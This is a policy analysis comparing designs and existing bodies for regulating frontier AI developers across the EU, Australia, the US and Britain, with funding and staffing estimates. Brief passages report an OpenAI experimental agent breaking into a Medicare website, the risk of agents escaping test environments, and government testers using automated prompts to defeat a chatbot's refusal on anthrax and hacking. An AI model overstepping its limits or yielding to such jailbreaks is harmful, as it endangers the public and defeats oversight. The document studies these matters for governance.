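Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set targets, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and license several private regulators to meet them. Each developer would have to hire one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let standards slip.

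Ball's voluntary certification plan and the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills also rely on private bodies to check developers.

The credit-rating comparison is a much stronger objection here, because developers would choose and pay their own regulators. If seven frontier developers shared three regulators, each regulator would have two or three clients. A regulator that failed a client's model might lose that client, and with it a third or half of its income. The government would also struggle to notice a lax regulator, because the disasters it wants to prevent are rare enough that years might pass without one.

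Assigning developers to regulators by lottery would remove most of this pressure, but also much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The government could keep some competition by paying more to regulators that found flaws others had missed, but it would then need expert staff to judge which flaws were serious.

### Should the testers also regulate?

In Britain, the argument is about whether the AI Security Institute, which already tests new models, should gain regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues that the AI Security Institute should remain a technical body. ControlAI wants to turn it into a regulator that licenses developers.

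The case for limiting the body to technical work is strongest while developers can choose whether to give it access to their models. A developer is more likely to reveal a model's weaknesses to scientists who want to understand them than to officials who could use them to stop a launch. If the scientists also had to process licence applications by a deadline, they might have to drop research on new dangers. But if the body has no powers, a developer can refuse to share a model with it or ignore its findings.

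Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models and let a separate regulator decide what to do with the results. The institute's scientists would not have to defend a ban in court, and the regulator could not change a test result to suit its decision. Companies would probably still be more guarded than they are now, since anything they revealed could reach the regulator. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to understand a warning and act on it quickly.

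A similar division would suit the United States. An SRO could draft technical standards and do routine examinations, while a government agency decided whether to block a model, since the courts may require a government decision anyway. The SRO would be worth the extra complexity only if it could recruit experts the agency could not. The ratings below are judgements, because government regulators, such as the European AI Office, and technical institutes appear to be the only forms that exist yet for frontier AI.

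| Form | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agency | Fairly strong against developers, weak against the president | Slow to write rules, but able to act directly | Depends on what Congress lets it pay | Direct, through Congress and the courts |
| Supervised SRO | Moderate against both | Fast, except on rules that cost every member | Strong | Indirect, through the supervisor and the courts |
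| Technical institute without powers | Weak if access is voluntary, stronger with a legal right to test | Fast to test, unable to act | Strong | Limited, since others make the decisions |
| Separate bodies for standards, tools and evaluation | Strong if the outside funding lasts | Slow, because several bodies must cooperate | Strong but scattered | Unclear when something goes wrong |
| Competing private regulators | Weak while developers choose and pay them | Fast | Varies between regulators | Through licences the government can withdraw |

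## How much of such a regulator already exists?

The proposed regulator would have a defined set of firms to cover, a legal right to examine their models and records, power to act on what it finds, and staff with the technical knowledge to judge the evidence. The European AI Office appears to be the only existing body with all four, and it could not use its powers until August 2026. Britain and the United States have skilled testers, but companies can refuse them access. Australia has announced a regulator but has not yet written the law to create it.

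### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which takes the formal decisions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The set of covered firms is fairly clear. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. European rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, while the state bills concentrate on disasters that kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

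The Commission's mildest power is to demand documents and information. If the answers do not show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of outside experts who advise the Office. The developer must then provide access through a software interface or other technical means, which can include handing over source code.

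If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission gives an order, the Office can open talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, officials could therefore have sought a binding promise to fix the problem before considering withdrawal.

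The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, disobeying an order or withholding information, whereas the EU's overseers of financial technology suppliers can fine only for obstruction. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. The maximum would be €180 million for a developer with a turnover of €6 billion, and €15 million for a forty-person company with a turnover of €60 million, a quarter of its turnover.

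Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how they can meet their duties. For these companies, the Office mainly checks whether they follow the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and the Commission has said that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information.

The Office's powers have some large gaps. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including very large ones such as Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model that entered the Medicare website, so the Office might have had no authority over a similar breach in Europe.

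Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can order the developer of a general-purpose model to change it. But the Act's provisions on these models give the Office no express right to enter the developer's premises, so it might have to examine the model from outside. They also don't require data centres to report large training runs. The European authorities that oversee technology suppliers to financial firms can inspect a data centre, though they cannot order its owner to change anything. A European regulator with both sets of powers would be much closer to what the proposals describe.

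By December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model under these powers. This is weak evidence that the Office has been idle, because it can request information and may settle problems without telling the public. European enforcement also tends to be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. A developer might replace its best model several times in two years, so the Office would have to work much faster to affect a particular release.

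### Australia's planned regulator

In May 2026, Australia's government defended its decision not to create a single AI regulator. MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said AI would be embedded in "every single part of our economy" and that existing regulators would deal with it in their own sectors.

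The policy began to change in July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national standards for AI, and the prime minister said he would put them into law. Then, on 10 November, after the review of the Medicare breach, the government announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory safety and security rules for frontier developers. This only partly reverses the earlier policy. The government calls the regulator "targeted" and plans rules for only a handful of developers, so the existing regulators could still oversee how hospitals and banks use AI.

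Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, sets out the duties in the government's statement. Companies would have to secure their models at every stage of development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and allow independent evaluations. They would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly and publish their safety and security frameworks. They would also have to respond to changes in the rules and technology.

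The phrase "every stage" could make Australia's coverage wider than the EU's. Companies would have to start securing a model before its release and report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. An internal agent breaking into someone else's website would fit that description.

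The regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would carry out the independent assessments. In a July speech on the institute, Charlton described its subject as "risks we cannot yet fully evidence". This arrangement resembles the split between testing and regulating that some people want in Britain. It would work only if the law required the regulator and the institute to share information quickly, and the government has not explained how they would do so.

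The government has given no compute or revenue threshold, no start date and no scale of penalties beyond calling them "significant". It defines frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which clearly covers the largest developers but might miss the small open-weight developer in the earlier example.

It is also unclear how the law would treat incident reports. Piper Alderman notes that the November statement did not say whether the law would limit how officials could use the information that companies disclose. The review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, but also considering new criminal penalties. One possible offence would apply to a company that had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused.

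The Medicare case shows why ministers want clearer law. Information Age reports that the Australian Federal Police said in November it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. It was also unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

Most frontier developers are foreign, so Australia would have to influence them mainly by making compliance a condition of operating there. It already takes this approach with its eSafety Commissioner, an online safety regulator created in 2015, who now enforces a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. But an Australian regulator would struggle to inspect a training run in Texas without American help. The government hopes that persuading companies to train models in Australia would give it more "access and influence", but this could also put the regulator under pressure to go easy on companies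 whose investment the government wants.

The same package of standards would cover data centres, though mainly their energy use. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards. The government promised further details by the end of 2026 and plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

### The American federal government

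One part of the US Commerce Department can test frontier models and another can order a company to withdraw one, but no law connects their work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on agreements with developers to test their models. According to CSIS, by June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. A developer that has not signed an agreement can decline to take part.

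After Anthropic gave a restricted group access to a version of Mythos in April, White House officials considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only once they had been "proven safe". But the executive order of 2 June created only a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to their models. Officials have no power under the order to delay a release if a model does badly in tests.

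The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers how the companies police themselves. AP reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. An auditor hired under the Accord would have only the access the company agreed to give.

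The Accord and the CAISI agreements also involve overlapping but different groups of companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI take part in both. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, but CSIS did not list them among the developers with testing agreements. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord. The United States therefore has no official list of frontier developers whose models the government can examine.

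Commerce did use a compulsory power against Fable 5, but that power came from export law and did not depend on any finding by CAISI. The officials who could act therefore had no standing right to examine the model first, and CAISI's testers had no such authority themselves.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the president's Super Intelligence Force. His appointment gives one senior official responsibility for the subject, and intelligence officials may know about threats that developers do not. But a presidential task force cannot create new legal duties for private companies, so Clayton would have to rely on powers that agencies already hold or ask Congress for new ones.

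### Congress after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has changed most since the November elections. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the original bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

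The most important change may be that the new version of the bill would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state that required independent audits could then keep them even if Congress settled for something weaker. Companies would dislike having to follow several sets of rules, which may make it harder to keep a Republican co-author.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a broader framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and government and independent experts would test those systems continuously. A developer could release a covered model only after independent auditors verified that the developer met the standards. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed, including to investigate serious incidents, according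 to MeriTalk.

Cantwell's framework would require developers to provide access that they now give voluntarily. It also lists the escape of autonomous agents from secure testing environments among the risks, which would bring internal tests within its scope. MeriTalk's account describes no new regulator and does not explain who would stop a developer that released a model after failing its audit. NIST has little experience of compelling companies to act, so Congress would probably have to give enforcement to another part of government.

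Cantwell could now return as committee chair, because Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44. They will also have at least 259 seats in the House. But both majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or every Democrat plus about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

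The FRONTIER Act and the other AI bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Members also disagree about who should write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Republicans and Democrats have formed a House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, which could help a bill win Republican votes. Unlike a congressional committee with subpoena power, the caucus cannot compel a company to provide evidence.

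### Who can inspect under state law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This gives California some information about unreleased models. But the companies write both the assessments and the summaries, and the law does not provide for state inspectors to check them.

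In July 2025 the legislature added a requirement that developers hire an independent evaluator, but removed it from the final text. CSIS reports that developers now have to disclose only whether they used one.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required independent evaluations, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee the law and receive information from developers. The department has long experience of examining firms, but not of testing AI models.

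Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes independent audits compulsory. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that annual audits will begin in 2028. Private firms will check whether a developer complies with the law, and they may see internal records that officials in California and New York do not. But a compliance audit does not have to test whether the model is dangerous.

None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have. The laws apply only to developers, so data centre operators do not have to report large training jobs. A state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the rules, but this is slower than ordering a delay before a release. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a developer earning $6 billion a year would take in about an hour and a half to earn.

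### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in 2025, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament established it or gave it powers, so ministers could widen or narrow its remit, or close it, without passing a law.

The institute's technical staff have tested some of the most advanced American models, including Mythos, but only because the developers agreed. The Labour-supporting writer oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute cannot compel a company to cooperate and cannot act alone if it finds a serious danger. It can advise the developer to fix the problem and warn ministers, who also lack a specific power to order a frontier developer to change a model.

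Voluntary access may become harder to obtain as models grow more dangerous. Developers currently get free testing from experts and can tell customers that the government has examined their product. But Oliritchie argues that a developer could face a negligence claim if it released a model after a serious warning from the institute. This risk would give a company with doubts about its own model a reason to avoid testing, although the company could still benefit from learning about a danger early enough to fix it.

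Britain also depends on decisions made abroad. Anthropic's executives decided which organisations could use Mythos first, and the American government later cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5. British officials had no formal say in either decision. A British regulator could have set conditions for releasing the models in Britain, but it could not have forced Anthropic or the American government to supply them.

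Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, Labour did not introduce a frontier AI bill and mainly let existing regulators control how people use AI in their own sectors. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, but it cannot make the government legislate, and no bill appears to have followed by December.

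Britain's regulators have compulsory powers over designated cloud companies, but only to protect the financial system. Those powers would not let the AI Security Institute examine a new model before release.

The table compares the main bodies and proposals on the four features. The entries for the bills and Australia show what the plans would provide.

| Body or measure | Defined set of firms | Access by right | Power to act | Technical staff |
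| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European AI Office | Yes, by compute threshold and designation | Yes, mainly for models on the market | Yes, including restrictions and fines, but apparently unused | Yes, with outside experts |
| Australia's planned regulator | Frontier developers, not yet defined | Planned, through independent evaluation | Planned penalties, amounts undecided | Planned, through the AI Safety Institute |
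| CAISI and the June executive order | Only companies that agree | No | No | Yes |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | No legal right | No | Company auditors |
| Clayton's task force | None set by law | None of its own | None of its own | Unclear |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Planned | Planned, partly through private auditors | Planned, through the Commerce Department | Mostly private verifiers |
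| Cantwell's framework | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Planned, for testers and auditors | Unclear | Government and independent experts |
| California | Yes, by compute and revenue | Reports and summaries only | Court penalties | Little role in testing |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, by compute and revenue | Reports and filings, with no compulsory outside evaluation | Court penalties | New office in the financial regulator |
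| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Yes, large developers | Yes, for private auditors | Court penalties | Private auditors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only companies that agree | No | No | Yes |

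## Who would staff it, pay for it and protect its secrets?

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies that test frontier models, has just over a hundred technical staff. A regulator would need testers like these, as well as staff to supervise companies, track chips, investigate accidents and defend its orders in court.

| Job | Main work | Where recruits could come from | How scarce they are |
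| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm supervisor | Follows one developer, reads its risk reports and questions its staff | Bank regulators and AI companies | Supervisors are easy to find, but few understand AI |
| Model evaluator | Designs tests and tries to defeat safeguards | AI companies, universities and existing institutes | Very scarce |
| Security engineer | Checks whether a thief could steal a model or a model could escape its test environment | CISA, intelligence agencies and security firms | Scarce |
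| Compute analyst | Compares records of chips and electricity with developers' accounts | The Commerce Department's export bureau | Fairly scarce, but the bureau could lend some |
| Investigator | Reconstructs incidents and interviews witnesses | The SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department | Available |
| Lawyer | Drafts orders and defends them in court | Any large agency | Available |

Model evaluators are the hardest staff to replace, because few people can do the work well and AI companies compete to hire them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at the British institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

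The regulator could borrow compute analysts more easily, since the export bureau already investigates where chips go. The bureau also has far more money than the government's AI testers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million, though Congress has not yet passed the bill.

CISA has fewer security engineers to spare. It lost about a third of its workforce after President Trump returned to office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed around 600 more people and might take a year to hire them. The government can still attract technical staff, since a separate federal programme, the US Tech Force, has recruited nearly 500 engineers from private companies. But their job is to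 secure government systems, and many may never have tested a frontier model.

### What the existing bodies can afford

| | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre | European AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year, before an increase announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
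| Pay | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | Federal scales, most of which stop just below $200,000 | The EU's ordinary staff scales |

The British staff figure comes from DSIT (2026), the department that runs the institute. DSIT also reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The annual budget is estimated from the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts American funding at about one-eighth of the British level. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That money may be spread over several years, so it cannot be added directly to the annual figure.

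The American centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its funding has not increased. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. A bill from Representative Obernolte would double that, although he thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

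Thomas puts the benchmark salary for a very good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, roughly five times the top of the British scale. Yet many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and some call it a government "tour of duty". Interesting work and a sense of public purpose can make up for much lower pay, but they may be less persuasive for routine jobs, such as reading a developer's security reports every week for five years.

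### An illustrative budget

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. An AI regulator that assigned 20 to each of six developers would need 120 supervisors. Suppose it also had 80 technical staff to test models, analyse compute records and protect its own systems. At $1 million each, the annual cost would be:

(6 × 20 + 80) × $1 million = $200 million

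This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the pay bill, because Thomas's figure is for engineers and most supervisors would earn less. The table shows how much the total depends on pay.

| Pay assumption | 120 supervisors | 80 technical staff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million for everyone | $120 million | $80 million | $200 million |
| $300,000 for supervisors, $1 million for technical staff | $36 million | $80 million | $116 million |
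| The British maximum of about $195,000 for everyone | $23 million | $16 million | $39 million |

None of these totals includes pensions, secure offices or testing. Renting 1,000 advanced chips all year at $2 an hour each would add about $17.5 million. Investigators and lawyers would also add to the cost, unless other agencies lent them.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The $200 million budget is about 0.03 percent of that. The industry could easily afford the regulator, but Congress would find it harder to fund, since even the $39 million version would cost almost four times what Congress now gives CAISI.

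### Money from Congress

If Congress funded the regulator through annual appropriations, developers could not threaten to withhold its income, though they could lobby the members of Congress who set its budget. Elected politicians would also have to defend the cost in public.

The main drawback is that the amount can change sharply from year to year. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that a federal fund for new government computer systems received $100 million in 2018, $25 million in each of the next three years and an extra $1 billion in 2021. Congress took back $100 million in 2024 and provided only $5 million for 2026. An engineer with a secure job at an AI company would have good reason to hesitate before joining a regulator funded this way.

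Steady funding does not guarantee independence either. CAISSI's budget stayed the same, but in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials would make the move. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some outsiders think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. A legal duty to publish results by a fixed date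 would address that risk more directly than changing the centre's source of funding.

### Fees on developers

Bank regulators commonly charge the firms they supervise. If six developers shared the $200 million equally, each would pay about $33 million a year. That would be a little over half a percent of the hypothetical developer's $6 billion in AI revenue.

If the fee were compulsory, a developer could not withhold it over a test result it disliked. But with so few payers, the regulator's decisions could still affect its own income. If it revoked one developer's licence, it would lose a sixth of its budget. The law could prevent this by fixing the total raised from fees and dividing it among the remaining five developers, who would then pay $40 million each. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the regulator time to adjust if a developer went bankrupt.

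Fees paid to private verifiers need more safeguards, because a developer may be able to choose its verifier. ARI would route these fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. That limit is hard to set because the market is small. A verifier that worked only for the six developers would get at least a sixth of its income from its largest client, so it could not meet a cap below about 17 percent.

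A regulator that does not rely on Congress for money is still vulnerable to the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 the acting director Trump had chosen declined to request the next instalment. Congress could prevent this at an AI regulator by making its payments automatic.

### A levy on computing power

Thomas would charge compute providers instead, and expects them to pass the cost on to their customers. Both the leading developers and companies that run foreign or open-weight models on American computers would then contribute. With more companies paying, each developer would have less influence over the budget. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on compute.

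A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million a year if customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing power it covered. A hospital that spent $1 million on cloud computing would pay $1,000, even if it never used a frontier model. That is a small burden, but the hospital could fairly ask why it was paying to supervise much richer companies.

The levy would spread influence less widely than Thomas suggests, because several of the largest compute providers also develop AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would collect much of the money, and some of it would come from their own use of compute. The law would also have to cover developers that own their data centres, because they could otherwise avoid the levy by renting less compute.

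A minimum rate would not guarantee a minimum income. If compute spending fell by half in a slump, the same 0.1 percent would raise only $100 million, perhaps just when several weakened developers needed closer supervision. A minimum in dollars would solve this, with a higher rate in bad years or a reserve from good years covering any shortfall. The levy would then probably be steadier than appropriations and less dependent on a few developers than fees, but many of the people paying it would have little to do with the danger.

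Companies can also give support in kind. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, and that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million of credits for their models. The laboratory will not regulate these companies, so the gift creates only a modest conflict of interest. A regulator should not accept similar credits for its tests, because a developer could offer less after a bad result. The regulator would instead need a legal right to run the models it examines.

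### Why spies would want to get in

The regulator would see unreleased models from all six leading developers, which Nguyen and colleagues warn would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. A spy there might learn how all of them protected their models and which flaws none had fixed, whereas a spy inside a single developer could steal only that company's secrets.

Even if supervisors examined every model on company premises and left the weights there, their notes would need protection. Even a short description of an unfixed way around a model's safeguards could help a criminal. The regulator could keep each developer's records on a separate system, delete sensitive details once a flaw was fixed and record who opened each file. Separate systems would make it harder to compare companies, so a few people would still need access to several of them.

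If evaluators run secret test questions on a company's computers, the company might record them. Moving the model to the evaluators' computers would avoid this but create another copy to protect. A sealed computer in the company's building might protect both the questions and the model, provided that neither the evaluators nor the company could open it alone. Until that technology is reliable, evaluators could use each set of secret questions once at a particular company and then replace it, which would be safer but make testing more expensive.

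Leaks can also come from staff. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work. If the regulator were a private industry body, Congress would probably need to extend that rule to its staff and contractors.

### Clearances and three levels of disclosure

Some tests would draw on classified information about foreign hackers or biological weapons, so some staff would need security clearances, which take time to get. In September 2026, about 250 people whom CISA wanted to hire were waiting for clearances. A new regulator could start recruits on unclassified work, such as reviewing incident reports, while they waited.

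Clearance rules also shrink the pool of experts. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests in the United States. Many leading AI researchers there are foreign. Britain's institute has recruited abroad, and the leader of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is American.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore limit classified work to a small group within the intelligence community. The group would use secret intelligence to help evaluators improve their tests, but government would not write the tests. For example, if the group knew that foreign hackers were studying the control systems of water plants, it could advise the evaluators to test models on such systems without revealing which hackers it was watching or how.

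The results would go out at three levels:

- **Unclassified ratings**, which anyone could read. The public might learn that a model was highly capable of attacking industrial equipment.
- **Confidential findings for the developer**, such as the prompts that got past its safeguards and the model's answers.
- **Classified details of the capability**, such as a working method for shutting down a particular kind of pump.

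The hardest boundary to draw is between the second and third levels. A developer cannot fix a flaw if the engineers responsible are not allowed to see it, and some of those engineers may be foreign. The confidential findings should therefore include whatever the developer needs to fix the flaw, unless sharing it would be more dangerous than leaving the flaw in place.

Officials may also classify too much, since they are more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for excessive secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues want the three levels defined from the first day because national-security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has set their limits. But if officials neglect security, the United States might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. A reasonable safeguard would be to require a public rating for every model tested and let a judge or cleared congressional committee review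 anything withheld.

### Moving between companies and the regulator

Secondments, in which a company lends an employee for a fixed period, could give the regulator expertise it cannot afford to hire. Thomas would use secondees on the committees that draft technical rules and leave supervision to permanent staff. This division is sensible because an OpenAI engineer who spent six months examining Anthropic would return with a rival's secrets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, which would expose far less confidential information.

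Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also wants experts to join CAISSI for tours of duty. Short tours keep knowledge current, but a supervisor who plans to return to industry in two years may be reluctant to anger a future employer.

A cooling-off period would bar former staff, for a set time, from joining companies they had supervised. ARI proposes such restrictions and would also rotate examination teams between developers. A broad ban could badly hurt recruitment, because an evaluator barred from all six frontier developers for two years might have to leave the field or accept a much lower salary. Barring evaluators only from companies they had recently examined would be easier to accept, though someone who had examined all six would still need compensation. If the regulator paid each such person $300,000 a year for two years, ten departures would cost $6 million.

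A regulator would have to require recruits to sell any shares they own in AI developers, since an official who owned shares in a developer could profit from approving its model. Some recruits may lose far more money from this rule than from the cut in salary. Ian Hogarth, who helped found the British institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A $10,000 stake that kept pace with that increase would have grown to $2.25 million.

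Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government after graduating. The licence that Thomas proposes for developers' safety officers could help, because holders would keep it when they changed employers, as actuaries keep their qualifications. Neither measure would produce experienced evaluators quickly, since a student who started a four-year degree in 2027 would not graduate until 2031.

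ARI expects the work to outgrow the government's staff and would eventually let accredited private verifiers do more of it. The government would always keep a share of the examinations in every subject so that its own staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would give Congress a chance to close a regulator that had failed, but anyone recruited in the eighth year would be joining one that might soon close.

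## What does the record of bank, nuclear and aviation oversight show?

Governments already supervise banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers closely, so their record gives some idea of what an AI regulator could achieve. The best statistics come from banking, because there are thousands of banks to compare. Nuclear accidents and crashes caused by design flaws are so rare that the evidence on nuclear and aviation oversight consists mostly of investigations into particular failures. Those investigations can make supervision look worse than it is, because problems that inspectors get fixed rarely lead to long public reports.

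### Do closely supervised banks take fewer risks?

Supervisors spend most of their time at large or troubled banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would make supervision look harmful.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used an accident of geography to get around this problem. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries have hardly changed since 1913. Each district's supervisors give extra attention to its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would probably get extra attention in St. Louis but not in New York.

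The researchers matched roughly the five largest banks in each district with lower-ranked banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity, market share and type of business. According to timesheets from 2006 to 2014, supervisors spent about twice as many hours on the top-ranked banks. The researchers then compared the two groups' results from 1991 to 2014.

The share of loans in serious arrears was about a quarter lower at the closely supervised banks, and their earnings were about 40 percent less volatile. The difference was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks had similar profits to the others and grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervision was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in the volatility of earnings. That fall reduced the risk of default as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage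 points of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would have.

This is good evidence that supervision reduces risk, but not direct evidence that it prevents failures, which were too rare in the sample to study. The matching also excluded the largest banks, because no similar bank ranked low in another district. The timesheets don't show what the supervisors did with the extra hours or how well they did it. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. However, they cite two studies by other researchers that found banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisory offices closed.

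### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Examiners' strictness matters as well as time. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, switching every year, or every 18 months for small banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners between 1996 and 2010. The schedule was fixed in advance, so whether a bank was in trouble should not have affected which examiners it got.

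Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and state examiners made most of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

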